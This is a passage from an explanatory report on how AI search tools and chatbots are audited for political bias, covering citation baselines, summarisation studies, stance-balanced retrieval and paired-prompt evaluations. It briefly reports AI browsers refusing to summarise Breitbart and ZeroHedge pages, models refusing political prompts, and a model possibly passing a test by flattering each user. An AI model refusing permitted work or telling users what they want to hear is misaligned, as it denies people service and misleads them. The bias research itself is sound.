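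### What share would be balanced

Suppose an audit finds that every news site a system cites has an undisputed rating, and that 50% of the citations go to left-leaning outlets, 35% to centrist ones and 15% to right-leaning ones. Whether the system cites left-leaning outlets too often depends on the baseline, the set of shares the auditor treats as balanced. The table shows how many percentage points each group is above or below three possible baselines.

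| Baseline | Its shares (left/centre/right) | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33/33/33 | +17 | +2 | −18 |
| The supply of outlets | 50/35/15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What people read | 35/35/30 | +15 | 0 | −15 |

The argument for equal thirds is that a political view shouldn't be cited less because fewer outlets hold it. Anyone can check whether a system meets the target, and nobody can change the target by launching new websites. Equal thirds suit questions on which the public is divided and the evidence doesn't favour either side, but they can produce false balance on questions of fact.

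However, thirds are a natural choice only because the scale has three categories. AllSides uses five, two of them on the left. Equal fifths would give the left 40%, and the system in the example would be only 10 points over that share.

Equal thirds also lead to an odd reading of Yang's results. OpenAI's models gave left-leaning outlets 14.5% of their news citations, 19 points less than a third. By this standard, the models cited both the left and the right too little, and their main fault was citing the centre 52 points too often. Yang concluded that they favoured the left because they cited it far more than the right. Both calculations are correct, but liberal and conservative critics would choose different ones.

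Comparing citations with the supply of outlets helps show where a lean comes from. If half of all suitable outlets lean left, a system that picked outlets at random would cite left-leaning ones about half the time. An auditor who finds that share has no evidence that the model or the retriever added a lean. No one can fairly accuse the developer of creating the imbalance, though the developer may still want to correct it.

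Supply isn't fixed or neutral. If there are 100 outlets, divided 50/35/15, and a campaign group launches 20 left-leaning sites that pose as local news, the left's share rises from 50% to 58%. A system that cites the new sites in proportion would still count as unbiased. Counting articles instead of outlets doesn't help, because a group can publish as many articles as it likes.

Licensing deals also affect which outlets a system can use. Poynter (2024) describes a reporter's election searches on ChatGPT in November 2024. Only 32 of the first 100 links came from sources without a licensing deal with OpenAI, and ChatGPT declined to quote from a Florida newspaper that was suing OpenAI. An auditor could limit the count to outlets that a system is allowed to use, but then the developer's business decisions would help define what counts as unbiased.

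A minimum standard of reliability can reverse the verdict. Otero counted the outlets that score above 40 on Ad Fontes Media's reliability scale, and only about 9% of those outside the middle band are on the right. In the example, the right receives 23% of the citations outside the centre (15 of every 65), so the system cites the right too much relative to its share of these outlets.

The case for using readership is that it reflects what the public has chosen. In the example, right-leaning outlets make up 15% of the supply but 30% of what people read, which could happen if conservatives concentrate on a few large outlets. A system that gives these outlets 15% of its citations underuses sources that many people rely on. This matters most for a public service, since people of every political view pay for it.

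But people don't choose outlets only for their accuracy, and an outlet's popularity is weak evidence of whether it has a good article on a particular question. If most conservatives get their news from one television channel, matching readership could mean citing that channel's website in almost every political answer. The result would also depend on whether the auditor counted visitors, page views or hours.

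The Icelandic researchers used a related baseline, the politics of the population, rather than how often people used each outlet. The two baselines can give different results, because a system could match the population's politics exactly by citing small outlets on each side and still never cite the broadcaster that most people use.

Ordinary search results are another possible baseline. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* compared the sources in AI answers with the links that search engines returned, and found state-controlled and state-aligned media in both at largely similar rates. An earlier study, which Yang summarises, ran more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries and found that an AI search tool leaned slightly less to the left than Google News.

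Comparing a chatbot's citations with search results shows whether people see different sources when they switch to the chatbot. Because both systems answer the same question, the comparison also accounts for topics that one side covers more. It can't show that the sources are balanced, since the search engine may lean to one side too, and a chatbot that cited the same sources would still get a perfect score.

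Search results and the supply of relevant articles are the most useful baselines for an auditor who wants to know whether an AI system adds a political lean. They are less useful to a developer deciding what users ought to see, because that decision is partly political and can't be settled by counting outlets or readers. Both should choose a baseline before counting citations, because the same citations can yield a 17-point bias towards the left or no bias at all, depending on the baseline.

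## What models do with a balanced set of sources

Even if the retriever returns exactly the share of sources from each side that the developer chose, the language model still has to condense several articles into one short answer and leave some of their content out. Researchers have tested this step by giving models equal numbers of sources from each side and examining the answers.

### One article from each side

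The most direct test is PoliFrameQA, in which Lai and colleagues paired each of 1,907 questions with a left, a centre and a right article. They started with 3,066 sets of articles from AllSides' news round-ups, had GPT-4o mini write a question about each set, and kept only the questions that could be answered from each of the three articles alone. If an answer draws mostly on one side, the reason is therefore unlikely to be a lack of material from the others.

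To find out what each article could contribute, GPT-4o mini answered every question three times, using a different article each time. Another model split these answers into about 71,400 single facts. Most of the facts appeared in more than one side's answer. Of the facts that appeared in only one side's answer, about 5,200 were "informationally biased", meaning that including or stressing them could sway a reader's opinion, even if they were true.

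People judged 594 of the facts, usually five per fact, and an automatic detector labelled the rest. All five people thought "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" was biased, none thought "Netanyahu is 70 years old" was, and they split two to three on "Mark Morgan expressed confidence". The detector agreed with the majority slightly better than one person typically agreed with the others, so the labels are usable but far from certain.

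Each model then received a question with all three articles. Lai and colleagues scored its answer on three measures:

Coverage = neutral facts in the answer / all neutral facts available

BiasRatio = biased facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

SBias = one side's biased facts in the answer / all of that side's biased facts

The neutral facts include everything the detector did not label as biased, with duplicates removed. SBias has a separate value for the left, the centre and the right.

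Suppose 20 neutral facts are available, the left and right articles have two biased facts each, and the centre article has none. A model writes an answer with ten facts, nine neutral and one from the right's two biased facts. Coverage is 9/20, or 45%, and BiasRatio is 1/10, or 10%. SBias is 1/2, or 50%, for the right and 0% for the left. BiasRatio would still be 10% if the biased fact had come from the left, which is why the sides need separate scores.

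The table shows the results for all 1,907 questions.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.7% | 11.3% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |

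Every model reproduced roughly half or more of each side's biased facts. The models don't seem to have filtered these facts out at all, since they used biased and neutral facts at roughly the same rate, as a model that ignored slant would. Llama 2 used a larger share of the biased facts than of the neutral ones. GPT-4o mini's scores are hard to compare with the others' because it also wrote the reference answers.

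The evidence that models favour one side is much weaker. The four models other than GPT-4o mini all reproduced more of the right's biased facts than of the centre's, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and each gap could be due to chance. When the team had three of the models answer 100 of the questions again, the gap changed direction between runs for two of them.

Over many questions, the models used biased facts from the left and the right at similar rates, but a single answer can still be lopsided. Questions had fewer than three biased facts on average, and the models used about half of them, so many answers probably contained one or two, possibly from the same side.

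### Larger models and attempts to remove bias

On a subset of 500 questions, the larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 reproduced more of every side's biased facts than the smaller versions, while coverage barely changed. The largest increase was in the share of biased facts that Qwen2.5 reproduced from centre articles, which rose from 53.0% with the 7-billion-parameter version to 65.6% with the 72-billion-parameter version. Newer models were no less biased than older ones of about the same size. Several of the newer models reproduced the centre's biased facts most often, whereas the older models had tended to reproduce the right's more than the centre's.

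Lai and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing bias in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Two changed only the prompt, either asking for neutrality or explaining what left, centre and right reporting look like. With Qwen2, these prompts lowered BiasRatio from 10.0% to about 7%, but also lowered Coverage from 54.0% to about 44%. The strongest method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the less biased one. It cut Qwen2's BiasRatio to 2.4% and its Coverage to 20.6%. The team concludes that the methods worked mainly by making the model include less.

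The large drop in BiasRatio is hard to reconcile with the rest of that result. After this training, Qwen2's answers contained fewer facts overall but a slightly larger share of each side's biased facts than before, which should have raised the ratio. If the ten-fact answer in the example shrank to five facts and kept its one biased fact, its BiasRatio would double to 20%. The loss of useful information is clear, but the apparent gain in neutrality needs checking.

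The articles were excerpts averaging 87 words, which gave the models much less to choose from than full reports would. The articles always appeared in the order left, centre, right, so an effect of their position could be mistaken for an effect of their politics. Some articles may also not match their outlet's label. None of the models was a frontier model, and Google built one of the five in the main test, TxGemma, for drug research. The results are good evidence that balanced sources don't automatically produce neutral answers, but they don't show how often the best current chatbots fail.

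The questions may also have influenced the answers. In the example that Lai and colleagues print, the model is asked how Dan Bishop's association with Donald Trump influenced his victory in a North Carolina election. Its answer concentrates on Trump's rally for Bishop, which the Fox News excerpt covers, but anyone answering that question would have had to write mostly about Trump.

### What summaries take out

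Summarising one article is simpler than combining three, and it shows whether shortening a text adds a political lean by itself. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They ran all three on 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, producing 41,331 summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then rated every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

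The browsers reduced bias more often than they introduced it. On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a less biased summary, while 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one.

Some of this improvement may come from mistakes in the ratings. GPT-5.2 matched a human rater on 80% of a small sample. If it wrongly rated a neutral article as left-leaning and then rated the summary correctly, the browser would seem to have removed a bias that was never there. The totals are a better guide, because rating mistakes should affect articles and summaries similarly.

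| Text | Left | Neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% |

By this measure Comet changed very little and Edge changed a lot. Among texts that leaned either way, Edge also raised the left-leaning share from 54% in the original articles to 63% in its summaries. Someone who read equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles through Edge would see a milder slant overall, but the summaries that still leaned would more often lean left.

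All three browsers also softened support for Republicans more than criticism of them. On average, 41.2% of pro-Republican articles got a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. For Democrats, the two figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. After reading examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect differences in how the articles express support and criticism. A summariser that drops praise but keeps reported accusations would produce such a gap if the pro-Republican articles consisted mostly of praise.

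The study left out Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Its averages therefore don't cover two prominent sites on the right, and an AI tool might not process these sites if a developer included them in a balanced list.

These findings are more encouraging than those from PoliFrameQA, but the two studies measured different things. Xia and colleagues rated the framing and tone of a whole text, while Lai and colleagues tracked individual facts. A summary can drop an article's angry adjectives but still keep its one-sided choice of facts. The browsers were also newer products working on full articles, which could explain some of the difference.

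Removing bias from a summary isn't always an improvement. If the only conservative source in a set is an opinion column, removing its opinions also removes the conservative argument. A user who wants to know what each side thinks needs that argument at full strength and clearly attributed.

### Choosing documents by their stance

Balancing outlets by lean can fail before the model writes anything, because left and right outlets sometimes take the same side, as The Canary and The American Conservative do on the arms industry. An alternative is to sort the documents by their stance on the user's question, regardless of outlet.

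Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this on 210 questions about 42 controversial topics. They are not the team behind the DomainDemo audience scores. Their retriever first ranks 50 documents. A small classifier then labels the top 20 as for, against or neutral, and the system picks the top two for, the top two against and the top neutral one. If a group has too few documents, the system looks further down the ranking, then fills any remaining gap with whatever ranks highest.

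Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer of three to five sentences from the five documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rated each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the team averaged the ratings. They tested the method on two collections after adding accurate but one-sided documents, all in favour in one and all against in the other, so that there was an imbalance to correct.

| What the model received | Collection skewed in favour | Collection skewed against |
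|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five documents, with an instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents, with an instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction included a warning that the documents might be one-sided and a direction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side equally. It had little effect by itself, presumably because it can't supply arguments that the documents leave out. Most of the effect came from balancing the documents.

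In the collection skewed in favour, the score was still clearly above zero with balanced documents. Classifier mistakes don't explain this, because the score was +0.137 on the 146 questions for which the classifier had labelled all five documents correctly. For some of those questions, the system may not have found two documents for each side. Yang and colleagues also saw small remaining leans in favour with other models, and suggest that these could come from the models' own views, the judge's standards or the style of the added documents.

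The documents' stance also mattered more than the variety of their content. The team compared their method, which balances documents by stance, with a standard one that picks documents whose content differs as much as possible, though such documents can still argue for the same conclusion. In the skewed-against collection, the standard method selected fewer of the added documents, but its answers scored −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing by stance.

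### Why an average near zero can mislead

A score of +0.024 can come from one-sided answers that nearly cancel out or from mostly neutral answers. The average of 205 answers is +0.024 if 105 argue for a proposal and 100 argue against it, and also if five argue for it and 200 are neutral. A user would get a one-sided answer every time in the first case and hardly ever in the second.

The published margins of error make it possible to estimate which case is closer to the truth. Each answer scores −1, 0 or +1, so the scores vary more when more answers take a side. The share of answers that take a side is roughly

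n × (m / 1.96)² + s²

where n is the number of answers, m is the 95% margin of error and s is the average score. For Claude with balanced documents and the instruction, in the collection skewed in favour, n is 206, m is 0.09 and s is 0.024, which gives about 43%. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a slightly worse average of +0.045 in the same test, but its margin of error was only 0.036 on 200 answers, which gives about 7%.

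These figures are rough because the formula treats every question as independent, although each topic had five related questions. That overlap is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. Claude's average is closer to neutral than Gemma's, but far more of Claude's answers seem to have taken a side.

In the original collection, without the added documents, balancing and the instruction together hardly changed the average stance, from +0.043 to +0.033. They did make the answers more complete, raising GPT-5.4's average rating for coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of five. Two people who compared 50 pairs of answers also preferred the balanced version. On an ordinary collection, then, the main benefit may be that users see more of the arguments.

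Sorting by stance is fast and fairly accurate. On a graphics processor, labelling 20 documents took about 1.5% of the time Claude needed to write an answer, and the classifier was correct on about 90% of the added documents. Judging whether a text supports a particular proposal is probably easier than placing it on a general political scale, which models mostly got wrong in *Left, Right, or Center?*.

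The test made it even easier, though, because a language model had written the added documents to be clearly one-sided and the neutral documents came from Wikipedia. News reports are often less explicit. The method also needs a question with two sides. When a user asks what happened in Congress this week, there are no sides to sort documents by, and on a settled question of fact the method would search for two documents that support the wrong answer.

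### Document order and the model's own lean

Equal numbers of documents may fail to cancel out because the model gives some positions in the list more weight than others, or because it has a lean of its own. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe both effects with one equation. For two documents, the average lean of a model's answers is approximately

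w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + b

where d is +1 for a conservative document and −1 for a liberal one, w is the influence of that document's position, and b is the model's own lean.

Suppose the first position has a weight of 0.4, the second has a weight of 0.2, and the model leans slightly left, with b at −0.1. If the conservative document comes first, the result is

0.4 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) − 0.1 = +0.1

If the liberal document comes first, it is

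0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) − 0.1 = −0.3

The same two documents shift the answers to the right in one order and to the left in the other. If a developer shuffles the order, the effect of position averages out over many questions, but the model's own lean remains, leaving an average of −0.1. To bring that average to zero, about 58% of the documents in each position would have to be conservative.

Zhao and colleagues measured the weights for four open models by varying the document at each position in lists of two, three and five documents and recording the answers. They tested both political bias and gender bias. The equation predicted the results for new combinations in 17 of 24 settings, so it is a useful but imperfect approximation. Each position mattered less as the list grew longer. Some positions had negative weights, which means that putting a conservative document there made the answers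 more liberal.

The team then used the equation to choose documents that were relevant to the question and whose predicted effects cancelled out. This substantially reduced the lean of the answers in most settings. However, the method gives the model more sources from one side than the other, so a developer may have to choose between balancing the sources and balancing the answers. If the developer in the example used 58% conservative documents, an auditor who counted citations would report a lean to the right, even though the answers were balanced on average.

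The case for correcting the answers is that users read the answer and seldom open the sources. But the correction depends on how a model weights its sources, which differs between models, so the developer would have to measure it again after each update. Someone would also have to decide what a neutral answer is. Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem by having the model choose between a liberal and a conservative option that were equally plausible, but real answers are rarely a simple choice between two options.

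Their measure also counts a refusal as zero. They point out that a system that refused every question would be useless but have no measured bias, so a developer has to report both the average lean and how many questions the system answered.

### Whether the outlet's name changes the result

Source balancing usually leaves an outlet's name attached to its article, and models respond to the name as well as the text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred certain outlets, and mostly the same ones, whereas a model judging only the content would choose each outlet about half the time. The smallest models had weak preferences or none.

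The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides. For each event, a model chose one of three articles, one each from the left, the centre and the right. They ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles. They shuffled the order of the articles, so position can't explain the results.

Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing them the outlets' names made them even more likely to pass over right-leaning articles. The models chose right-leaning articles much more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for the left and centre.

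This doesn't prove that the models were treating conservatives unfairly. A model can't check most of what a news article says, so an outlet's record is useful evidence, and a careful human reader would consider it too. But earlier studies found that models give right-leaning outlets lower reliability ratings than human experts do, so the models may be applying that evidence unevenly. Choosing one article also differs from writing an answer based on all three, and the preference might be weaker when the model has to use every source. The most capable models in the test were also small commercial ones such as GPT-4.1 mini.

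A developer could avoid the problem by removing the outlets' names before the model writes its answer and adding the citations afterwards. The model then could not discount an outlet that often publishes false stories, so the developer would have to exclude such outlets earlier. It also could not write that a claim comes from Fox News or The New York Times, which readers may want to know.

Hiding outlets' names would also give some protection against impostors. Khan and colleagues found that models treat different versions of an outlet's name alike if they look similar. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the X handle. A partisan site that chose a name similar to a respected newspaper's might therefore benefit from the newspaper's reputation.

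Attribution can affect how a model judges political claims as well as news stories. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. Its answer seems to have depended on whether the opinion suited the speaker rather than whether it was right.

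If models treated news outlets this way, they might give less weight to an unexpected argument, such as a conservative magazine's case against a war. Khan and colleagues' results show little sign of this, since right-leaning articles did better under the names of left-leaning outlets. But a person's nationality and a newspaper's name may affect models differently, and neither experiment tested how models treat an outlet that argues against its own side.

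### How the question steers the search

All of these experiments start after someone has chosen the documents. In a real system the retriever chooses them, and its choices depend on how the user words the question, so a partisan question might bring up partisan articles. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly.

The study used about 17,000 AllSides articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on every story. GPT-5 mini wrote 3,723 pairs of questions. Each pair covered the same aspect of the same story, with one question worded as someone on the left might ask it and the other as someone on the right might. In one pair about the federal minimum wage, the left-leaning question asks whether a rise is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asks whether it distributes job losses unfairly.

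The lean of the retrieved articles is

(R − L) / k

where R and L are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles among the top k. If the top ten contain five articles from the right, three from the left and two from the centre, the lean is +0.2. A retriever that ignored the user's politics would have about the same lean for both questions in a pair.

All six retrievers in the test favoured articles that matched the question's politics. OpenAI's retriever and BM25, an older method based on matching words, showed gaps about twice as large as those of the four open models. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern with 2,552 real questions from two political forums on Reddit. Shared vocabulary explains only part of the pattern, since the gaps in the paired test remained largely intact after the team adjusted for wording.

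A retriever is supposed to find articles that resemble the question, so someone who asks about job losses should get articles about job losses. But this also means that a developer can fill a collection with equal numbers of articles from each side and still give every user a list that favours the user's own views.

Averages can hide this problem too. If left-leaning questions produce lists with a lean of −0.2 and right-leaning questions produce lists with a lean of +0.2, the average over all users is zero. An auditor who asks only neutral questions might also find nothing wrong.

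To prevent this, the developer has to set the shares of left- and right-leaning articles in the list the model receives for each question, as Yang and colleagues did with stances. That guarantees articles from both sides, but the question's wording can still affect which articles the retriever picks from each side. If a user asks why a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, the retriever may return the left-leaning article closest to that view. The developer could reduce this risk by searching for articles from both sides with a neutral rewording of the question. The developer could then check the result by asking the question in both political wordings and comparing the two lists.

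## Judging the answer instead of its sources

Developers can test a model's answers, as well as its sources, by asking the same question in two political wordings. This method needs no outlet ratings, so they don't have to decide whether CNN belongs on the left or in the centre. They still have to decide what makes an answer fair, and AI companies, academics, journalists and the US government have chosen different definitions.

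### Paired prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic released a test built on pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing political positions. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and the other for an essay against them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a version of the test with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task.

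A Claude model grades the answers. For the main score, even-handedness, it judges whether the tested model engaged with both prompts with similar depth and quality. A model that defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence scores poorly, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The grader also records whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused the request.

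The table shows even-handedness scores from four dates. The 2025 scores come from Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. The October 2026 score comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), a machine-run news site's article about an Anthropic announcement.

| Date | Model | Even-handedness |
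|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

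Anthropic revises the test from time to time, so a difference of a point or two between scores from different dates means little. But the two Mythos scores are from the same round, both without a system prompt. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, Mythos 5 failed about 69 of the 1,350 pairs and Mythos 5.1 about 23. Anthropic attributes the improvement to humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position, where the newer model treated the two sides more alike. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5.

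At 99%, a model fails only about 14 pairs, so the test can show little further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as only slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

The Stochastic Parrot also tested Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own, using a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge passed the two models on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is consistent with Anthropic's 99%, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm it, since a model that passes 34 of them could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%.

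The choice of grader can change a score by more than a few points. Anthropic repeated the original test on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, an appendix to the 2025 release, the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude failed both kinds of pair. Llama 4's 66% therefore partly reflects how much substance the grader required.

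Some of the disagreement may be due to how the grades are produced. Claude's grades come from the probability it assigns to each possible grade, and Anthropic sets the threshold for a pass. If Claude assigns a 60% probability to a pair being even-handed, the pair passes at a threshold of 50% and fails at 70%. GPT-5's probabilities aren't available, so Anthropic had to use the grade GPT-5 wrote and couldn't match the two thresholds exactly.

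The main objection to paired prompts is that they reward equal treatment even when one side has much better evidence. If a tester asks for an essay arguing that humans are warming the planet and, in a separate prompt, for one arguing that they aren't, an honest model should write a weaker second essay and might then fail the comparison. A perfect score is a sensible goal only if nearly all the topics are disputes about values.

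A model can also pass by telling each user what they want to hear. Two equally enthusiastic answers, one for a socialist and one for a libertarian, are comparable in depth and quality. The separate score for opposing perspectives gives some protection against this, since an answer that only flatters the user won't mention the other side.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI grades each answer separately. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has one neutral question, two from a liberal viewpoint and two from a conservative one. One question in each pair uses emotionally charged language. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative question, the user says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military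 isn't defending it.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model looks for five kinds of bias in each answer, which the company calls axes.

| Axis | What counts as bias |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the political slant of the question |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
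| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate viewpoint and leaving out others, when the user didn't ask for one side |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a good reason |

The grader then gives the answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The rubric is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity don't score 0. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the company reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. It does not appear to have published new results since.

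The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. The bias was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation, while refusals and dismissive language were rare.

OpenAI's method catches a fault that paired prompts can miss. If a model gives every partisan an equally fiery answer, the paired answers match, but OpenAI's method counts each one as escalation. Paired prompts are better at catching a small but steady difference in effort, because an essay for one party may look fine until a grader compares it with the better one the model wrote for the other party.

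OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If 1% of its answers concern politics, 0.01% of all answers equals 1% of the political ones.

The evaluation leaves out answers that use web search, because OpenAI treats retrieval and source selection as separate systems. ChatGPT could therefore score well and still rely on a partisan website for an answer about a candidate.

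Outsiders can't easily check the results either. Brookings points out that OpenAI gave little detail about how it developed the questions and no way to reproduce its work. Brookings also calls Anthropic's evaluation opaque, but Anthropic has published its method and prompts, so anyone can rerun the evaluation with another grader. Both companies still evaluate themselves using their own models as graders, and a grader with a political lean could rate an answer that shares its lean as neutral.

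### People as judges

Anthropic says it wants Claude to describe political views so accurately that the people who hold them would agree with the description. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that the company calls this the "Ideological Turing Test". Researchers can check for agreement by surveying those people, whereas an AI grader can only estimate whether they would agree.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed people answers from AI models and asked whether each answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the study among those that found a liberal slant.

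Perceived slant is easy to understand, and a company can't improve its score by choosing a more lenient AI grader. But the hostile media effect can distort the average. An answer that each party thinks favours the other can score the same as one that everyone considers fair. Stray and colleagues add that a refusal may have no slant and still be useless. They also object to sorting people only by party, because many people disagree with their party on particular issues.

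Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a more demanding standard, maximum equal approval, in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under this standard, an AI system should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would approve of, with the same approval rate on every side. To approve, people only have to accept that the answer represents their view fairly, among others. They can still disagree with parts of it or prefer a different answer.

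To apply the definition, researchers first discard any answer if an alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. From these, the researchers choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 American political issues. They took 200 questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from Reddit posts and collected five models' normal answers. They also had GPT-5.4 write three other versions, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

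| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was the best equal-approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
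| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The gap between how much liberals and conservatives like an answer isn't enough to judge it by. On average, both groups liked Grok's normal answers almost equally, as they did the balanced ones, but both liked the balanced ones more. Liberals liked the other four models' normal answers more than conservatives did.

GPT-5.4 lost little approval by using the simple two-paragraph format. Compared with its normal answers, approval rose by 0.08 among conservatives and fell by 0.03 among liberals. On average, people's approval of the balanced version was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that gave only their own side's arguments. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. One participant rejected balance on school vouchers, writing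 that there "are not two sides of this coin".

A developer who uses this method doesn't need a left-right scale, because the sides are whatever positions people hold on the issue. This helps even in the United States, where the team found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to being liberal or conservative. But the method is expensive, because someone has to survey people about every answer. The participants also came from a paid online panel and judged single answers, so their judgments may not predict how they would feel about a chatbot after months of use.

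### When one side is wrong about the facts

Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values. For instance, they asked whether people favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. Equal approval is much harder to defend on a question of fact.

Suppose a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, and researchers survey people who accept the evidence that vaccines don't and people who reject it. The approval rates here are invented.

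| Answer | People who accept the evidence | People who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Says that vaccines don't cause autism, and stops | 90% | 10% |
| Says the same, then explains why some parents worry and responds to them | 75% | 40% |
| Gives both claims equal space | 55% | 55% |

All three answers are on the Pareto frontier, because switching from any one to another makes one group less happy. The third wins because it makes the groups equally happy, even though it is the only one that misleads the user.

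Stray and colleagues expect people to prevent this by refusing to approve of misleading arguments. That may not be enough, because even if only 30% of those who accept the evidence approve of the third answer, its gap is 25 points, still smaller than the second answer's 35. Choosing the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied group would give a better result, because the second answer would win with 40%, against 30% for the third. The team found that the choice between such rules made little difference in its study, but the study had no questions like this one.

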